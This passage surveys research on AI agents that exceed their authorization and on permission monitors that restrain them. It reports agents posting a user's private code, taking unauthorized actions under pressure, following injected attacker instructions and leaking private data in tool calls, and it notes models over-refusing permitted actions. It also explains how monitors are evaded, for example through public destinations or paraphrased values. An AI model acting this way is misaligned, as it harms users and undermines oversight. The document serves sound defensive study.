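Few workplace agents compete for a reward, so a broader test is useful. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) turned 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions into 286 tasks. In one, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent finds the answer but also posts the user's sensitive code there under the user's name.

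The researchers ran four models with three sets of agent software, for 6,864 runs in total. In 19.2% of the runs, the agent carried out at least one action that the task's authors had marked as unauthorized. The agents could complete these actions because the test environment deliberately left them possible. Each task also put the agent under some pressure to overstep, so the rate isn't an estimate for everyday use.

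In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than when the material contained a malicious injection (17.6%). A defence that looks only for injected instructions would therefore miss many of these violations. Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference overall.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This is a correlation, and the simulated user always refused proposals that went too far, whereas a tired employee might approve them. *DelegationBench* (2026) also notes that Zhang and colleagues measure only overreach. It cites another benchmark in which models often refused permitted actions because they looked risky.

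### Can every task have its own permissions?

Least privilege would give an agent only the permissions for its current task, which would leave P − D empty. *Permitted but Unauthorized* rejects this remedy as unachievable at scale. Companies grant permissions by role, change them slowly and do not rewrite access policies for each support ticket, but assignments can change every hour.

This is a fair description of administrators working by hand, but the study's own monitor reads the assignment record and enforces it on every call. In effect, the monitor limits the agent's permissions to one task without changing the account's permissions. It can do this because the record lists who owns each incident. For most requests, software first has to work out what the task needs. Dantuluri and Sundi avoided this problem by specifying those needs in advance for their broker.

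PAuth, a system described in *Beyond OAuth* (2026), automatically derives permission for particular operations, including their values, from the user's request. On its own benchmark, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every adversarial call. Surapani and colleagues warn that dividing a request into permitted steps can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may contain requests that go beyond what the user intended. The coding system in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) reduces the second risk by limiting permissions before the agent reads any project files or tool results. Any helper agents receive permissions from within that limit.

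*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) finds the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers an agent's planned calls, asks the user to approve any new scopes, and rejects calls outside that set. On synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack, this added 1–6% to the running time. In a three-month simulation of Gmail use, the user had to confirm 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. The evaluation did not measure attempted or successful attacks.

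Language models chose permissions less precisely. For tasks that involved several applications, GPT-5 chose permissions that allowed 12% more operations than necessary, and Qwen 3 allowed more than twice as many. Zhu and colleagues also found six ChatGPT and Claude connectors that requested more access than they needed. The permissions for ChatGPT's Gmail connector covered 50 operations when 32 would have been enough.

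A minimal set of scopes can still be broad, since Slack's permission to send messages isn't limited to one channel. There may also be more than one minimal set. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their solution is unique. If one option allowed reading a whole calendar and another allowed editing a single event, neither permission would be clearly smaller than the other.

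Some tasks reveal their needs only as they proceed. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The agent doesn't know which tools it needs until it has read the list, and an attacker may have written part of the email. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, handle this in three steps:

1. A model writes an initial policy from the user's request, specifying the permitted tools and argument values.
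2. As the agent learns more, a model proposes changes to the policy.
3. Ordinary software determines whether each change would permit anything new. It applies changes that only narrow the policy and sends the others for approval.

In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the rate of completed attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the researchers had the system approve every policy change automatically. When people reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval. On Agent Security Bench, the rate of completed attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the remaining attacks used tools that closely resembled legitimate ones. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant without Progent, and its rate on AgentDojo fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

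The claim that least privilege is "not achievable at scale" is therefore too strong for tasks whose required permissions software can derive from a request or a plan. But the evidence that these systems work comes from benchmarks, not from a company's daily work, and *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes least privilege as rarely achieved in practice. The paper also cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary over 30% of the time, so agents can't be relied on to limit themselves.

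### Permissions tied to a purpose

*DelegateGuard*, from October 2026, adds a purpose to each permission. If a user asks an agent to summarize a confidential contract, trusted software creates a record that lists who holds the permission, its purpose, the kinds of data it covers, the allowed operations and destinations, and how many more times agents may pass it on. The first agent can give a helper permission to format the summary, but it can't add a destination. If the user cancels the task, the helper's permission ends too.

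Whenever an action would move data, a monitor outside the model checks it against this record. The researchers tested the monitor on five kinds of work: sorting email, scheduling, summarizing contracts, reviewing code and writing customer notes. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, proposed what an attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of 45 trials, respectively. The models only wrote requests, and no real tool ran. The monitor refused all of these malicious requests, as any correct implementation would, because each went beyond the recorded permissions.

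A harder test used an adversary that mostly stayed within those permissions. It could omit a label that marked data as confidential, pass a secret through the agents' shared memory, or put the secret in a message to an allowed destination. The researchers used scripted actions to compare the monitor with four baselines. A separate test used five actions taken after the user had cancelled the task and five that sent the wrong data to an allowed destination.

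| Defence | Attacks that leaked data (of 26) | Legitimate actions blocked (of 5) | Cancelled or wrong-data actions allowed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| List of allowed destinations | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Rules for where each kind of data may go | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Scanner that looks for the secret | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| *DelegateGuard* | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A list of destinations stopped as many leaks as the much more elaborate monitor. The monitor did better in the last column, where it rejected all ten actions. The scanner stopped every leak but also blocked messages that were supposed to contain confidential data.

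When the researchers ran complete workflows with scripted agents, the monitor cut the share of attacked runs that leaked data from 73% to 20%, and every legitimate task finished. The scanner eliminated leaks but let only 20% of legitimate tasks finish. The monitor's remaining leak rate reflects the choice of tasks, because code review, one of the five kinds of work, posts its results in public, and every attacked run of that kind leaked. Adding one unnecessary outside destination to the monitor's initial record let 30 of 45 attacks through.

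### Why a public destination defeats the monitor

The leaks in code review are unavoidable for a certain kind of monitor, and the proof is short. Suppose the invented company lets its assistant publish release notes that draw on engineering documents. The monitor considers the agent, the purpose, the kind of data, the operation and the destination, but it doesn't read the text or measure its length. The assistant could propose either of these posts:

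- "Version 3 fixes the login bug."
- "Version 3 fixes the login bug. The payment bug is still open, and here is how to exploit it."

In both cases, the monitor receives the same five facts: the assistant, release notes, engineering data, publish, and the public page. Because the input is the same, a rule that allows the first post must also allow the second, and anyone can then read about the payment bug. The same is true if the assistant publishes a whole document instead of a sentence. The company has to block both posts or use a check that can distinguish them.

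*DelegateGuard* states the result for "arbitrary secret content", but the result holds only if the label stays the same whatever the post contains. That was true in the adversary test, where the agent declared its own labels. If trusted software assigned the labels correctly, a post containing salaries would be labelled as personnel data, and the monitor could refuse it. The payment bug would still leak because it has the same label as the legitimate notes. GitLost worked in a similar way.

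The proof also assumes that the monitor ignores what the agent has read. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that records earlier actions and forbids certain combinations, such as reading confidential documents and then sending something outside the company. This system can stop a leak without examining the message. To test it, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into simulated AgentDojo tasks, so the result didn't depend on fooling a model. The defence reduced the success rate of attempts to send out data or money from 75–100%, depending on the workplace, to zero.

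But the rule would also stop the assistant from publishing ordinary release notes after reading confidential engineering documents. Someone has to list every dangerous combination, too. When Muruaga removed one combination from the list in another benchmark, 39.9% of attempted data thefts succeeded.

### Private data in tool arguments

Because permissions can't distinguish the two posts, a monitor may have to examine the values an agent sends. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, studied how often models put private data into tool calls where it doesn't belong. They asked five DeepSeek and Claude models to draft a product offer for an invented customer. Most versions of the task included a memo claiming that the launch process required the customer's age, gender, income or occupation. The models could see this information but weren't authorized to include it in the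 call.

In 60 of 120 sessions, the model put at least one private detail in the arguments of a tool call. The researchers captured the calls before any tool ran, so these were only attempts. Clear instructions made the attempts less common but didn't eliminate them. Private details appeared in 20 of 30 sessions with no visible privacy rule, and in 8 of 30 with the strictest rule, which explicitly took precedence over the memo. All eight involved Claude models.

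The comparison between models is unreliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, with private details in 5 of 24 sessions, but the software could extract arguments from only 14 of its answers. Among those 14, the rate was 36%.

Dong and colleagues also built a monitor that looks for protected values in each call and checks whether trusted records allow them for that purpose, destination and field. Unlike the scanner in the *DelegateGuard* tests, it can let confidential data through when the task requires it. When the researchers replayed prepared calls based on 12 sessions, the monitor blocked all 12 calls that copied the profile. In a second set, it blocked nine prohibited uses of the customer's occupation and let three authorized ones run. These tests show that the monitor works on simple cases, but they provide little evidence of how it performs on calls that models write themselves.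 It recognizes only exact copies and registered conversions, so a model that described a 48-year-old as "in their late forties" could get past it.

### Harm prevented and tasks lost

A defence that blocks every action stops all attacks but also keeps the agent from doing any work, so Surapani and colleagues want researchers to report wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as attacks stopped. ScopeGate's test of wrongful refusals covered only ten legitimate calls.

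Muruaga measured how forbidding combinations affected task completion in 949 pairings of an AgentDojo task and an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused everything that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some actions.

Muruaga also comes closest to a fair comparison of two defences, by running Progent with the same model and hand-written policies. Neither system let an attack succeed. Progent completed 59.7% of tasks in the simulated bank and 88.5% in the simulated office, compared with 58.8% and 86.7% for Muruaga's system. Both systems scored roughly 8 to 10 percentage points below Muruaga's undefended agent. This is good evidence that the two perform similarly on these tasks, though Muruaga built one of them and didn't publish the output from the Progent runs.

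Newer models change the trade-off between security and task completion. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested an authorization gateway with two current models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using 20 task-attack pairs per condition. No attack succeeded even without a defence. When there was no attack, the gateway's strict list of recipients reduced completed tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. The gateway also stopped seven calls that the models had directed at the attacker, so the absence of successful attacks didn't mean that the models never tried to comply with one.

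Attackers who keep changing their text can succeed more often than the fixed attacks in a benchmark. Muruaga cites results from Gray Swan's attack arena, where all 13 leading models complied with some of the 272,000 attacks, with success rates of 0.5–8.5%.

| Defence | Harm counted | Harm without → with it | Legitimate work without → with it | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor in *Permitted but Unauthorized* | Deadlines missed | 15 → 0 of 40 episodes | Both agents finished in 16 → 40 of 40 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
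| *DelegateGuard* | Leaks in complete workflows | 73% → 20% | 100% → 100% | Scripted agents |
| Progent, by Shi and colleagues | Completed attacks on AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same | GPT-4o |
| Forbidden combinations, by Muruaga | Data or money sent out after an inserted call | 75–100% → 0% | Down 8.6 or 13.9 points | Claude Haiku 4.5 for harm, Sonnet 4.6 for work |
| Gateway in *aiAuthZ* | Completed attacks on banking tasks | 0% → 0% | 100% → 80% | Two current models |

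All five rows count executed actions or their results in a simulation, but they can't be used to rank the defences. Progent had far more attacks to prevent with GPT-4o than the gateway had with its two models. The scripted agents never abandon a task, whereas a real model might. ToolFence lost only two points on AgentDojo, but with a different model and its own plans for each task. The monitor in *Permitted but Unauthorized* increased completed work by stopping agents from sabotaging each other, which wouldn't help an agent working alone.

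Tests that examine only tool calls can also miss failures elsewhere in an agent's software. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) planted faults, such as a forgotten instruction or an approval that the agent used twice, in 120 of 240 runs. A log of tool calls revealed 16.7% of the faults, while records of what moved between the agent's context, memory and outside systems revealed 98.3%. They chose faults that arise in those transfers, which favours the fuller records, but a company investigating a real violation may face the same kind of fault.

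### Two restrictions without a test of their own

None of these studies isolates the effect of the own-output rule. That would require running the same agent on the same tasks with and without the rule, and counting both the damage to other people's work and the corrections the agent could no longer make. The monitor in *Permitted but Unauthorized* comes closest because it confined each agent to its own incident. But "own" there meant assigned to the agent, not created by it, so the result doesn't show how the rule would work on a wiki.

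None of these tests isolates the effect of opaque handles either. ToolFence switched off individual checks to measure their effect, but handles weren't among them. In the experiment with the two releases, no agent interfered when its list left out the other's jobs. This hints that session handles might help, because they would also keep other people's items off the list. But the experiment changed which actions the agents saw and left the identifiers alone, so it can't show how much protection a company would gain by replacing page numbers with handles.
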